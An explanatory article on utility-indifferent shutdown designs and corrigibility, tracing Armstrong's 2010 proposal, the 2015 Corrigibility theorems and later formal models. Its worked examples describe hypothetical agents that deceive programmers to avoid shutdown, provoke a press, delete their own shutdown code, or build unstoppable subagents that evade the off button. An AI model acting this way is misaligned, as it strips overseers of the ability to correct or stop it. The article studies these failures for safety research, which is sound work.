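# The subagent problem for utility-indifferent shutdown designs

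## What is a utility-indifferent shutdown design?

A utility-indifferent shutdown design is a way of writing an artificial agent's goals so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not its overseers shut it down. The shutdown button is any signal the overseers use to tell the agent to stop. When they press it, the design adds to the agent's score the amount needed to make stopping and carrying on score equally well. The agent then gains nothing by keeping people away from the button or provoking them into pressing it. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed the idea in 2010. In 2015 he and three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky) recast it as a small mathematical model, which later writers on shutdown still use as a starting point.

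The wider aim is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets them alter it or turn it off and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and creates new systems. Soares and colleagues chose shutdown, a crude form of correction, because it shows the difficulties of corrigibility in a simple case, and they had no plan to fit literal buttons to real machines.

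### Expected utility and the motive to avoid shutdown

The agents in this literature are expected-utility maximisers. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

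Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which action is best. But when a designer joins two utility functions into one, shifting or rescaling just one of them can change the best action, and much of what follows depends on this.

An expected-utility maximiser can acquire a motive to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. If its utility depends on how many paperclips it makes, it expects to make fewer once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on whenever doing so takes few resources. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

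Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how far this reasoning applies. He argues that an agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for what people want, could weigh against staying on, so the fact that survival serves one goal does not settle what the agent will do on balance. He is objecting to the use of the argument to predict catastrophe from future systems. The objection does not affect the 2015 theorems, which establish which action an agent prefers if it has a certain utility function and certain beliefs.

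According to *Utility indifference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, an agent able to rewrite its own code would remove any shutdown routine its programmers added. The agent would still be searching for ways to make paperclips, and deleting the routine is one of them. The preference for shutting down on command therefore has to be part of the utility function.

Soares and colleagues reject two other quick remedies. One is to leave the agent uncertain about its goals, so that it learns them from people. If the programmers told it to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, trusting that they could voice their dissatisfaction if it misbehaved, the agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The other remedy is to subtract points for deception or for blocking the button.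 An agent with a reason to influence its programmers would then look for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent without such a reason, and they compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element next to the heating coil.

### The three-step model

The model of 2015 has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set.
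2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o, from which it learns which of these happened.
3. The agent takes a second action, a2.

The agent assigns a probability p(o; a1) to each observation o that might follow a first action a1. These probabilities allow the model to represent manipulation, since a first action such as lying to the programmers can make a button press less likely. A single utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores the whole sequence. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a later paper that takes up the same requirements, notes that U has the agent's entire run-time history as its input. So even when the agent ends up shutting down, U can depend on what it did beforehand.

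The agent plans backwards. For each pair of first action and observation it works out the best second action:

A2(a1, o) = the a2 that maximises U(a1, o, a2)

It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, on the assumption that it will follow up in that best way:

A1 = the a1 that maximises the sum, over all o, of p(o; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o))

The designer builds U from two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, scores outcomes when the button is not pressed. It is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and the button exists because that attempt may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, scores outcomes when the button is pressed, and is high for a safe and complete shutdown. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given and admit that this is unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it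 let go of its machinery at once, but dismantling the building first could keep parts of the agent running for days.

They then list five desiderata, requirements that any combination U of U_N and U_S should meet:

1. After a press, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press by some other route.
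4. U leads the agent to create subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands as well. A subagent is any agent that the original one builds, copies, hires or sets running, and a successor is a subagent that replaces it.
5. In every other respect, the agent maximises U_N.

Later authors often use a shorter list. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, asks for an agent that shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He notes that this list has no counterpart to Desideratum 4, so his notion of shutdownability is narrower than corrigibility. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because he does not assume that it would be wrong for an agent heading for catastrophe to encourage its own shutdown.

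### Why a simple switch fails

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is a switch, where U equals U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. To study this design, Soares and colleagues use a very simple U_S that assigns c_high to any second action that counts as shutting down and a lower value, c_low, to any other. If U_S only had to specify what to do after a press, any two values would work as long as c_high was larger. In the switch, the size of c_high matters because the agent also compares it with what it could get from U_N.

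Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 100 to running normally and 0 to shutting down, and its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5 if it deals honestly with them. Honesty then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Deceiving the programmers about its faults takes effort, which lowers the utility of running to 90, but it also cuts the probability of a press to 0.1. Deception therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81, so the agent deceives them.

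Raising the value of shutdown too far gives the agent the opposite incentive, to get itself shut down. Suppose shutdown is worth 200. If the agent is honest, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150. If it spends the same effort on alarming the programmers instead, it raises the chance that they press the button to 0.9. Its expected utility is then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 200 = 189, so it chooses to alarm them.

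Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper are the general form of these two calculations. Suppose that some manipulative action costs the agent an amount χ under U_N and lowers the chance of a press by δ. By Theorem 1 there is then a threshold such that, whenever c_high lies below it, U ranks the manipulation above honesty. The proof supplies the threshold:

(value of running after the manipulation) − (chance of no press under honesty) × χ / δ

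In the example this comes to 90 − 0.5 × 10 / 0.4 = 77.5. Theorem 2 gives the corresponding threshold above which the agent will give up utility to cause a press, which is 102.5 in the example. A c_high between 77.5 and 102.5 would keep this particular agent from manipulating the button, but only because it loses a fairly large amount of utility by doing so. If that loss falls from 10 to 1, the safe range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25, and as the loss approaches zero the only safe value left is 100, exactly what the agent gets by running.

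Soares and colleagues consider one of the two failures, provoking a press, potentially very dangerous, even though the agent ends up off. The programmers press the button when the agent behaves badly, so an agent that wants a press and cannot reach the button itself has a reason to do deliberate harm until somebody presses it. This is a good argument for keeping Desideratum 3 in general, but it doesn't apply to Thorstad's special case, in which an agent asks for a shutdown because it foresees a disaster.

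Setting c_high to the most that the agent could achieve under U_N without a press, here 100, fixes this simple version of U_S. But the designer may not know the right constant when building the agent, and the right value changes as events unfold. If the agent wins a lottery that makes running worth 500 while shutdown is still worth 100, honesty scores 300 and deception, with the same penalty of 10, scores 451. If its fortunes instead sink until running is worth only 20, honesty scores 60 and provoking a press scores 91. An agent that starts out indifferent will stay indifferent only if the compensation changes with its prospects.

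Thornley proves that the problem extends beyond expected-utility maximisers to agents that satisfy some weaker conditions, for example that their preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer. Roughly, such agents will try to prevent a press if they prefer the button unpressed, and to cause one if they prefer it pressed. He also proves that patient agents will accept losses early on to influence the button later. In both results, the agent tries to influence the button because it has a preference about whether it is pressed, and a utility-indifferent design is meant to remove that preference.

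### Armstrong's construction of 2010

The method for removing it comes from Armstrong's (2010) technical report *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first hint of defection. This offers little protection against a very capable AI, which would neutralize the explosives, the detonator or the guard before doing anything suspicious.

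Now suppose that the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, and that nothing else about it had changed. Seizing the detonator would add a step to its plan, and another chance of failure, for no benefit. If the AI defected, it would most likely leave the detonator alone, and the guard could use it to destroy the AI.

Programmers who knew what utility the AI attaches to defection could do this by giving the explosion the same utility, but they wouldn't need explosives, because they could set the utility of defection to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong wanted a method for when the utility function is too complicated for people to understand and they can't even define defection precisely.

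His answer was to make the AI indifferent to one narrow, well-defined event. Let X be a random event with two results, 1 and 0, such as a quantum measurement. Wire the explosives so that the guard's signal sets them off only if X = 1, and make X = 1 overwhelmingly likely. Then sort all possible worlds into groups, placing two worlds in the same group E if their histories are identical up to the moment of X. Each group divides into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0. Write U(E1) and U(E0) for the average of the AI's original utility u over each part, weighted by probability. The new utility function v is

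v(ω) = u(ω) for every world ω in E0

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E1) + U(E0) for every world ω in E1

The average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0), which is also its average over E0. So whatever has happened before X, the agent expects the same value of v from either result. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X therefore don't depend on the probability that X = 1. The construction doesn't require the programmers to know which worlds score highly under u or why.

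The worlds in each group need to share a history because a single correction for all worlds would not keep the agent indifferent as it learned more. Suppose a project is equally likely to go well, which makes running worth 200, or badly, which makes running worth 0, and shutdown is worth 0 either way. Adding 100 to the value of shutdown makes the agent indifferent at the outset, when running is worth 100 on average. But if the agent learns that the project has gone well, it compares 200 for running with 100 for shutdown and prefers to stay on. If it learns that the project has gone badly, it compares 0 with 100 and prefers to be off. Separate corrections of 200 for the first history and 0 for the second keep the agent indifferent whatever it learns.

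Armstrong thought that people were unlikely to manage the sorting of worlds themselves, and that handing the task to the AI could be dangerous. He preferred a quantum measurement for X because its probability stays fixed. If the agent became certain that X = 0 could not happen, the correction would require averaging over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, compared indifference with the simpler proposal of making an AI believe that nobody will ever press its off button. He argued that "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. Indifference instead changes the agent's values, so that it behaves as if the shutdown signal could never get through while its beliefs remain accurate.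 Armstrong warned that an indifferent agent has no motive to protect the button and might take it apart for raw materials, so a designer would also need more active measures.

### The correction term

The same 2015 paper extends the method from a single utility function to a change of utility function. An agent that has been maximising u and receives a signal to maximise v instead gets the new function v, minus what it expects to score under v, plus what it would have expected under u had the signal failed. Armstrong calls the two adjustments a subtraction term and an addition term. Soares and colleagues took over a variation of this and fitted it to their three steps:

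U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if no press occurs

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if a press occurs

where

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a1 and no press follows, and E[U_S | press; a1] is the shutdown utility it expects if it takes a1 and a press follows.

The correction term f has two parts. The bonus, E[U_N | no press; a1], gives the agent the utility it would have expected if the programmers had not pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The penalty, E[U_S | press; a1], is subtracted to cancel the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. f is negative whenever the agent expects more utility from shutting down than from running.

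The definition avoids circularity because f depends on the first action alone. Calculating f does require knowing what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. But when the agent chooses a2 after a press, f(a1) adds the same constant to every option, so the best a2 is the one that maximises U_S, and the designer can work that out before calculating f. In richer settings with many actions and observations, f needs a bonus part and a penalty part for every partial history to keep the agent indifferent after a lottery win.

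With f added, honesty now scores higher in both versions of the earlier example. When shutdown is worth 0, an honest agent has f = 100 − 0 = 100. It gets 100 without a press and 0 + 100 = 100 with one, so its expected score is 100 however likely a press is. Deception reduces the value of running to 90, so f also falls to 90, and the deceptive agent scores 90 with or without a press. When shutdown is worth 200, f is −100 for the honest agent and −110 for the one that provokes a press, so the totals are again 100 and 90.

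| Action | Value of shutdown | Chance of a press | Value of running | Score under the simple switch | f | Score with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Deception | 0 | 0.1 | 90 | 81 | 90 | 90 |
| Honesty | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 150 | −100 | 100 |
| Provocation | 200 | 0.9 | 90 | 189 | −110 | 90 |

The chance of a press no longer has any effect on the final column. Manipulation still costs 10 and now buys nothing.

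### Theorems 3 to 5

Soares and colleagues prove three positive results about this design. By Theorem 3, an agent that observes a press chooses its second action as a maximiser of U_S would, which satisfies Desideratum 1. The compensation f is already fixed by then, so it gives the agent no reason to ignore the button. In the example, suppose that under U_S shutting down is worth 0 and ignoring the button is worth −50. If the agent has dealt honestly and the button is pressed, shutting down gives a total of 0 + 100 = 100 and ignoring the button gives −50 + 100 = 50, so the agent shuts down.

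Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Let q be the chance of a press after a1. The expected utility of a1 is

q × (E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)) + (1 − q) × E[U_N | no press; a1]

Substituting the definition of f, the two U_S terms cancel and the first bracket becomes E[U_N | no press; a1]. Both branches then have the same value, q drops out, and what remains is

E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

The agent therefore prefers whichever of two first actions has the higher expected U_N on the supposition that no press occurs. It will not give up any U_N merely to change the probability of a press. This rules out the deception and provocation in the example, and every other manipulation covered by Theorems 1 and 2. It does not fully satisfy Desiderata 2 and 3, because the agent can still have an incentive to arrange for a press after bad news.

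By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed no press would come, and if no press does come it goes on acting like a U_N-maximiser. Soares and colleagues count this as meeting Desideratum 5, on a suitable reading of "otherwise", but the design entirely fails Desideratum 4, which concerns subagents and successors. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, restate the design as an algorithm, with f as a compensatory reward, and likewise describe the agent as in effect assuming, at its first decision, that a shutdown instruction cannot occur.

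The assumption affects only what the agent does. If asked for the probability of a press, the agent in the example would correctly answer 0.5. It must still treat both outcomes as possible, because each half of f is an average over cases in which the programmers did, or did not, press the button, and an average over cases with zero probability is undefined. This is Armstrong's zero-divided-by-zero problem again, and Carey and Everitt therefore require, in their proof that the design can work, that every instruction keep some positive probability whatever the agent does. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief" and treat it as one of three goals that indifference methods can serve. The other two are to make rewards depend on an event without motivating the agent to manipulate its probability, and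 to change seamlessly from one reward function to another, with the agent acting as though it had not seen the change coming.

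## Why does an indifferent agent pay nothing to keep its helpers stoppable?

An agent that plans as though nobody will press its shutdown button has no use for a stop routine in the machines it builds. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent with the corrected utility function U that is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could write this software so that the machines halt safely when the programmers press the button. This might take only a few minutes of programming time or a little computing power that could have gone into the building. Soares and colleagues show that the agent will not spend any resources on this, however little is needed and however much damage the machines would do if they kept running after a press.

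The control software is a subagent, or helper, and the agent that writes it is its parent. A helper is stoppable if it halts when the programmers press the parent's button, whether it receives the signal directly or through the parent.

Helpers matter after a press only if U_S takes them into account. The simple U_S used against the switch design gave c_high to any second action that counted as shutting down, so a parent that turned off its own hardware would get c_high even while its machines went on digging. Soares and colleagues therefore let U_S depend on the first action too, for instance on whether the parent has built a successor that nobody can shut down. They also assume that U_S gives a low score to any first action that destroys the agent's ability to shut down fully. The failure they go on to prove therefore doesn't come from a careless definition of shutdown.

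### Theorem 6

The proof needs a short name for each of the two averages that make up the correction term f:

v_N(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1]

v_S(a1) = E[U_S | press; a1]

The correction term is then f(a1) = v_N(a1) − v_S(a1). Now take two first actions, a and b. Action a is better under the normal utility, by an amount ε, and worse under the shutdown utility, by an amount δ:

ε = v_N(a) − v_N(b) > 0

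δ = v_S(b) − v_S(a) > 0

In the construction project, a is writing the unstoppable software and b is writing the stoppable software. By Theorem 6, the agent prefers a to b no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

Soares and colleagues prove this in one line, by pointing to Theorem 4. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. By Theorem 4, the expected utility of a is v_N(a), whatever the chance of a press.
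2. For the same reason the expected utility of b is v_N(b), even if the chance of a press after b is different.
3. The difference between the two is v_N(a) − v_N(b) = ε, which is positive, so the agent takes a.

The loss δ cancels out of the comparison. In the press branch, U_S is still lower by δ after a than after b, but f is higher by ε + δ, so the total is higher by ε.

Suppose the unstoppable software is worth 100 under U_N and −1,000 under U_S, and the stoppable software is worth 99 under U_N and 0 under U_S. The stop routine therefore lowers normal utility by one point. For the unstoppable software, f = 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, and for the stoppable software, f = 99 − 0 = 99. After a press, the totals are −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 and 0 + 99 = 99, the same as without a press.

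| Software | Value under U_N, no press | Value under U_S, press | f | Total after a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stoppable | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The agent rates the unstoppable software one point higher whether the chance of a press is 1% or 99%. It still rates that software higher when the programmers press the button, even though the machines then keep running and the shutdown utility is 1,000 points lower.

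Because the chance of a press has no effect on its score, the agent also loses a more legitimate reason for making its helpers stoppable. Soares and colleagues point out, in discussing the simple switch, that some actions that lower the chance of a press are innocent. An agent might take extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which might help convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. Suppose that writing the stoppable software reassured them enough to lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. Under the simple switch, an agent that preferred running to shutting down would value that reduction, but the indifferent agent would still compare 100 with 99.

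Theorem 6 holds for any two first actions with the stated values, and creating a helper is only one way to trade shutdown utility for normal utility. Carey and Everitt note that an indifferent agent may have no incentive to maintain equipment that it would use only during a shutdown. For example, if the construction agent could sell the machines' emergency brakes for scrap, and they were needed only in a shutdown, it would sell them.

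The same problem applies to the agent's own code. As the Arbital article on Armstrong's proposal explains, an indifferent agent that can modify itself will not retain its shutdown function. Deleting the function might free a little memory, which makes ε positive, and f would compensate for the resulting loss. Theorem 3's result about shutdown after a press assumes that the agent choosing the second action still runs on U, so it doesn't apply if the first action replaces the agent with a successor that runs on U_N alone.

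### Why a harsher shutdown utility changes nothing

Making U_S punish unstoppable software more severely or reward stoppable software doesn't help, because f cancels the change. If the designer lowers the value of unstoppable software under U_S from −1,000 to −1,000,000, f rises from 1,100 to 1,000,100, and the total after a press is still 100. If U_S gives 500 points for stoppable software instead of 0, f for that software falls from 99 to −401, and the total is still 99.

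The penalty half of f causes this. It subtracts the expected shutdown utility, which adds points when that utility is negative. The worse a first action makes the prospect of shutdown, the more the agent receives for taking it. The Arbital article warns generally, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." In this design the minus sign does not make the agent seek out bad shutdowns, because the compensation only equals the loss.

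The loss would affect the agent's choice if the correction f were fixed. Suppose the designer set f at 99 whichever software the agent wrote. Unstoppable software would then score −1,000 + 99 = −901 after a press, and with a press probability of 0.5 its expected score would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−901) = −400.5. Stoppable software would score 99, so the agent would write that. But a fixed correction brings back the lottery problem. To prevent that, f has to change with the agent's prospects, including those the agent creates by its own actions.

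The Arbital article describes a dilemma for an agent that makes many choices in a row. If the agent judges its plans by today's correction but will apply a different one later, it will disapprove of its future self's choices, a defect called dynamic inconsistency. If its utility function instead includes the corrections that will apply in each possible future, the agent is consistent, but a matching correction offsets any damage it does to its later performance under the shutdown utility, so it behaves as if U_N were its entire utility function.

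Soares and colleagues consider this failure harder to fix than the agent's incentive to arrange a press of the shutdown button after bad news. They suspect that calculating the expectations differently might remove that incentive. But compensating the agent for actions that destroy shutdown utility seems to them fairly central to the technique of balancing the two branches.

A severe U_S has some use at the second decision. Carey and Everitt's formal result on utility indifference uses a shutdown utility that subtracts a constant k if the system or any of its subagents is still running after the instruction to stop. The agent may be unsure at that point whether the overseer gave the instruction, but a large enough k makes obeying the better choice despite the normal utility at stake. The proof works only if the first decision has left some way to obey, and no value of k gives the agent a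 reason to leave one.

### The same choice without the correction term

The simple switch, which has no f, handles the machinery much better. At a press probability of 0.5, the unstoppable software scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, and the stoppable software scores 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 0 = 49.5. The agent therefore writes the stoppable software, and would do so even if the stop routine made the project worthless, because 0 is still better than −450.

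This holds even when a press is unlikely, because the agent has far more to lose after a press than the one point it gives up to protect itself. If q is the chance of a press, the agent prefers the stoppable software whenever 1,000 × q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above 1 in 1,001.

The same agent also has a motive to prevent a press, because once it has written the stoppable software, it gets 99 without a press and 0 with one. Making a press unlikely can then remove its reason to keep its helpers stoppable. Suppose that deceiving the programmers lowers its score by 9 points and cuts the chance of a press to 1 in 10,000. The stoppable software would score about 89.99 and the unstoppable software about 90.89, so the agent would leave out the stop routine. Under the simple switch, the agent keeps its helpers stoppable only while it considers a press likely enough to matter.

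With the correction term, the indifferent agent will not give up one point of its score to deceive the programmers or to make the machinery stop. Both results come from Theorem 4. If the chance of a button press makes no difference to the agent's score, the agent has no reason to alter that chance or to prepare for the press.

### When stoppable helpers cost the same, or less

Theorem 6 covers only the case in which the unstoppable helper is better under U_N. If the stop routine does not reduce the software's value, both kinds of software are worth 100 and U favours neither. The choice will then depend on an arbitrary detail of the program, such as the order in which it lists its options.

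In a discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a later post on the same problem, one commenter argues that a related design will create successors that resist shutdown, because an agent maximising its normal utility "has no reason to make its successor agents shutdownable". Another replies that the agent is merely indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable subagents. Both descriptions can be right for an agent that follows U_N exactly. It has no reason to make its successors stoppable and, when both kinds take the same resources, no reason to make them unstoppable. To predict that it will build unstoppable ones, the first commenter must also assume that they take fewer resources.

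A tie is still poor protection. A designer could add a rule that always picks the stoppable helper in an exact tie, but the rule would no longer apply if the stop routine lowered the agent's utility by even a thousandth of a point.

In the remaining case, the stoppable helper is easier to build. Suppose the agent adapts existing control software that already has a stop routine, and removing the routine would take work. If the stoppable version is worth 100 under U_N and the unstoppable one 99, the agent keeps the routine, but only for the extra point. It would make the same choice however much U_S rewarded runaway machines. If the agent later discovers that listening for the signal slows the machines enough to lose 2 points, the stoppable version drops to 98 and the agent removes the routine. Stoppable helpers may be easier to build or use for many ordinary reasons, but those reasons can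 affect the agent's choice only through U_N.

### After the press

Once the programmers have pressed the button, the agent does whatever scores best under U_S (Theorem 3), so it has reason to stop its machines. If it wrote stoppable software, it sends the stop signal and the machines halt.

If the parent wrote unstoppable software for the machines, it does the best it can after the press, and the figure of −1,000 already assumes this. Suppose −1,000 is the score for turning off the parent's own hardware while the machines run on, and −1,200 is the score for leaving the parent running too. With f at 1,100, the totals are 100 and −100, so the parent turns itself off. If it could also cut the machines' fuel supply, it would, even if that wrecked the half-finished building, because U_N no longer affects its choice. Before the press, it would not have given up one point of normal utility for the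 same result.

So the parent may want to stop its helpers just when it no longer can. Carey and Everitt's model allows for this by using separate variables for the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself. Shutdown counts as complete only when the system and any subagents have stopped. An agent can therefore decide to obey and still fail to shut down if its first decision created helpers that do not respond.

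On the first day of the project, the parent could already have predicted the runaway machines and that it would want to stop them. This prediction doesn't change its plans, because the compensation term f fully offsets the predicted loss.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* observes that an agent that just follows its normal utility until the shutdown button is pressed might create child agents that pursue that utility and resist shutdown. More generally, it might make commitments that leave it less able to switch goals later, such as a long-term contract that others will enforce after it has turned itself off.

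### Does the conflict arise for every normal utility?

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to the requirement that the agent behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed. A U_N-maximiser would take an action that is better by ε under U_N, however badly that action scores under U_S. Any design that meets the requirement must do the same, whether it uses their formula for f, another correction term or something else. Soares and colleagues conclude that the requirement is "in direct opposition to Desideratum 4", which asks the agent to create subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands.

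A small departure from exact indifference is enough to change the result. *Corrigibility thoughts I*, a post on making corrigibility survive the creation of subagents, notes that indifferent agents do not create corrigible subagents and do not care, before the change, about the other utilities they might come to have. It argues that an AI must care about every possible utility "at least a bit", unless giving it extra options can reduce expected utility, and it warns that the boundaries of its model are very unclear. Suppose the agent in the machinery example added a small fraction w of v_S to v_N. The unstoppable software would score 100 − 1,000 × w and the stoppable software 99, so the agent would write the stop routine for any w above 0.001. But it would then give up a point of normal utility before any press, which an exact U_N-maximiser would never do.

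Whether an agent can behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser and still build only stoppable helpers depends on U_N. A U_N-maximiser may take any first action with the highest v_N, and no others. If all of these actions leave the helpers stoppable, the agent can meet both requirements. If only some do, it may or may not build stoppable helpers, depending on how it breaks the tie. The two requirements are incompatible only if none do, because the best plan with stoppable helpers is then worth less under U_N than the best plan without them.

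The favourable case corresponds to one of four assumptions in a result by Carey and Everitt. They prove that, under these assumptions, utility indifference can produce an agent that shuts down whenever it receives the instruction. The relevant assumption is that every first decision that is best under the normal utility leaves some way to obey, so the guarantee no longer holds if even one option tied for best leaves none. The other assumptions concern matters such as whether the human asks for shutdown when it is needed, and they do not keep the helpers stoppable.

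Even in the favourable case, it is debatable whether the design satisfies Desideratum 4. If the desideratum is about behaviour, an agent that builds only stoppable helpers meets it, whatever its reasons. But Soares and colleagues wrote it as a requirement on incentives, and U adds no incentive to keep helpers stoppable beyond any already in U_N. The programmers could write one into U_N. If U_N took 2 points off for unstoppable software, that software would be worth 98 and the agent would write the stoppable kind. But the button is there in case U_N is wrong. If the incentive were part of U_N, a mistake that made runaway machinery look harmless would affect both the agent's ordinary conduct and its readiness to shut down.

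*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* claims that, under stated conditions, its agent can meet all the desiderata, including acting like a normal-utility agent before the shutdown button is pressed and building no subagents that resist shutdown. If it acts exactly like a normal-utility agent, the argument about best first actions applies here too, and the conditions must ensure that stoppable helpers are at least as good as resistant ones under the normal utility. Soares and colleagues briefly mention an exception to the failure, though not to the conflict behind it: Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure but still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

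The depth of the conflict also depends on how we read Desideratum 5, which says the agent should "otherwise" maximise U_N. Theorem 5 satisfies a strong reading, in which "otherwise" covers everything the agent does before a press. On a weaker reading, the agent would maximise U_N only after meeting the other four requirements. The five requirements would then be consistent, and an agent that spent one point on a stop routine would be doing as the programmers asked. Soares and colleagues conclude that there is a "tension" between the two desiderata and ask how much time and effort the agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. Anyone who adopts the weaker reading has to answer that question.

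On the stronger reading, a designer who wants stoppable helpers has to know that the best first actions under U_N all happen to allow them. When Armstrong proposed indifference, he had in mind utility functions that are too complicated for people to understand, so nobody could check this for them.

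## How was the problem recognised, and does it recur in later formal models?

In 2010, five years before Theorem 6, Armstrong considered how an indifferent AI might change its own design. An AI that can redesign itself may replace its utility function u with another, u′, if it judges that using u′ would better achieve the goals of u. With u′, the AI might no longer be indifferent to the explosives.

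Armstrong wrote F for the "filter" that turns an ordinary utility function into its indifferent version. Applying F a second time changes nothing, because after the first the two halves of every group of worlds already have the same average. He called a function that F leaves unchanged F-invariant, and showed that every such function is indifferent to X, the random event that decides whether the guard's signal gets through. The programmers could therefore check for F-invariance each time the AI changed its utility function. Armstrong thought the AI would find it hard to drop F without their noticing if F sat in one central, easily verified place in the code.

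He thought it evident that the AI would replace one F-invariant function with another unless it had some special reason not to, such as a rival who had sworn to blow up every AI with an F-invariant utility. But he added that this was "not automatically true". The AI might also undermine the indifference, for instance by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

Armstrong's expectation was reasonable for a safeguard that uses explosives. An AI that plans as though the explosives will never go off would consider it wasteful for a successor to spend effort seizing the detonator, so it has a mild reason to build one that leaves the detonator alone. The explosives also work without the AI's cooperation, whereas the agent in the 2015 design has to carry out the shutdown itself and therefore has to keep the code for doing so, which is a slight burden. Armstrong did not discuss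 copies or helpers outside the range of the explosives.

### Two papers from January 2015

*Corrigibility*, with its theorem on helpers, and Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* appeared at the same workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. Armstrong co-wrote the first and wrote the second alone. The two papers describe much the same behaviour, but *Corrigibility* treats it as a failure and *Motivated Value Selection* treats it mainly as a merit.

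Armstrong was writing about agents that learn their values from people, and he worried that such an agent would steer its learning to suit the values it already had. In his example, an agent is evenly split on whether it is right to bake cakes or to kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. Under its current values, each cake and each death is worth half a point, so one cake scores 0.5 and three deaths score 1.5. If it asks, the two outcomes are equally likely, and its average score is 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it avoids asking.

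The agent in this example goes wrong because it judges its future self's actions by its present values. Armstrong's remedy was to subtract one term and add another when the agent's utility function changes. His Lemma 4.3 states that an agent that maximises u now and will soon maximise v is indifferent between all actions it can take before the change that affect how much v it will later obtain but don't affect u. The formula subtracts the expected value of v when the change comes, so the difference is always zero, whatever the action does to that value.

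This is useful for a value learner, because an agent about to acquire new values has no reason to arrange the world so that those values will be easy to satisfy. But if u is the value of a construction project and v is the value of a safe shutdown, the agent is indifferent to writing a stop routine that changes v without affecting u (Lemma 4.3). If writing the routine lowers u at all, the agent leaves it out, as in Theorem 6.

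Lemma 4.4 shows how little such an agent prepares for a change it knows is coming. The agent can gain 5 points of u by acting now or 6 by acting later, but its values will have changed by then and it will no longer want to collect the 6. It still chooses to wait, so it gets neither the 5 nor the 6.

Armstrong recognised that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it, but granted that the behaviour may still be undesirable. In a footnote he acknowledged the two main issues raised in *Corrigibility*: the agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and it might create subagents that lack this machinery. He thought a small tweak to the framework might resolve both issues but did not specify one. He returned to helpers in a post that September.

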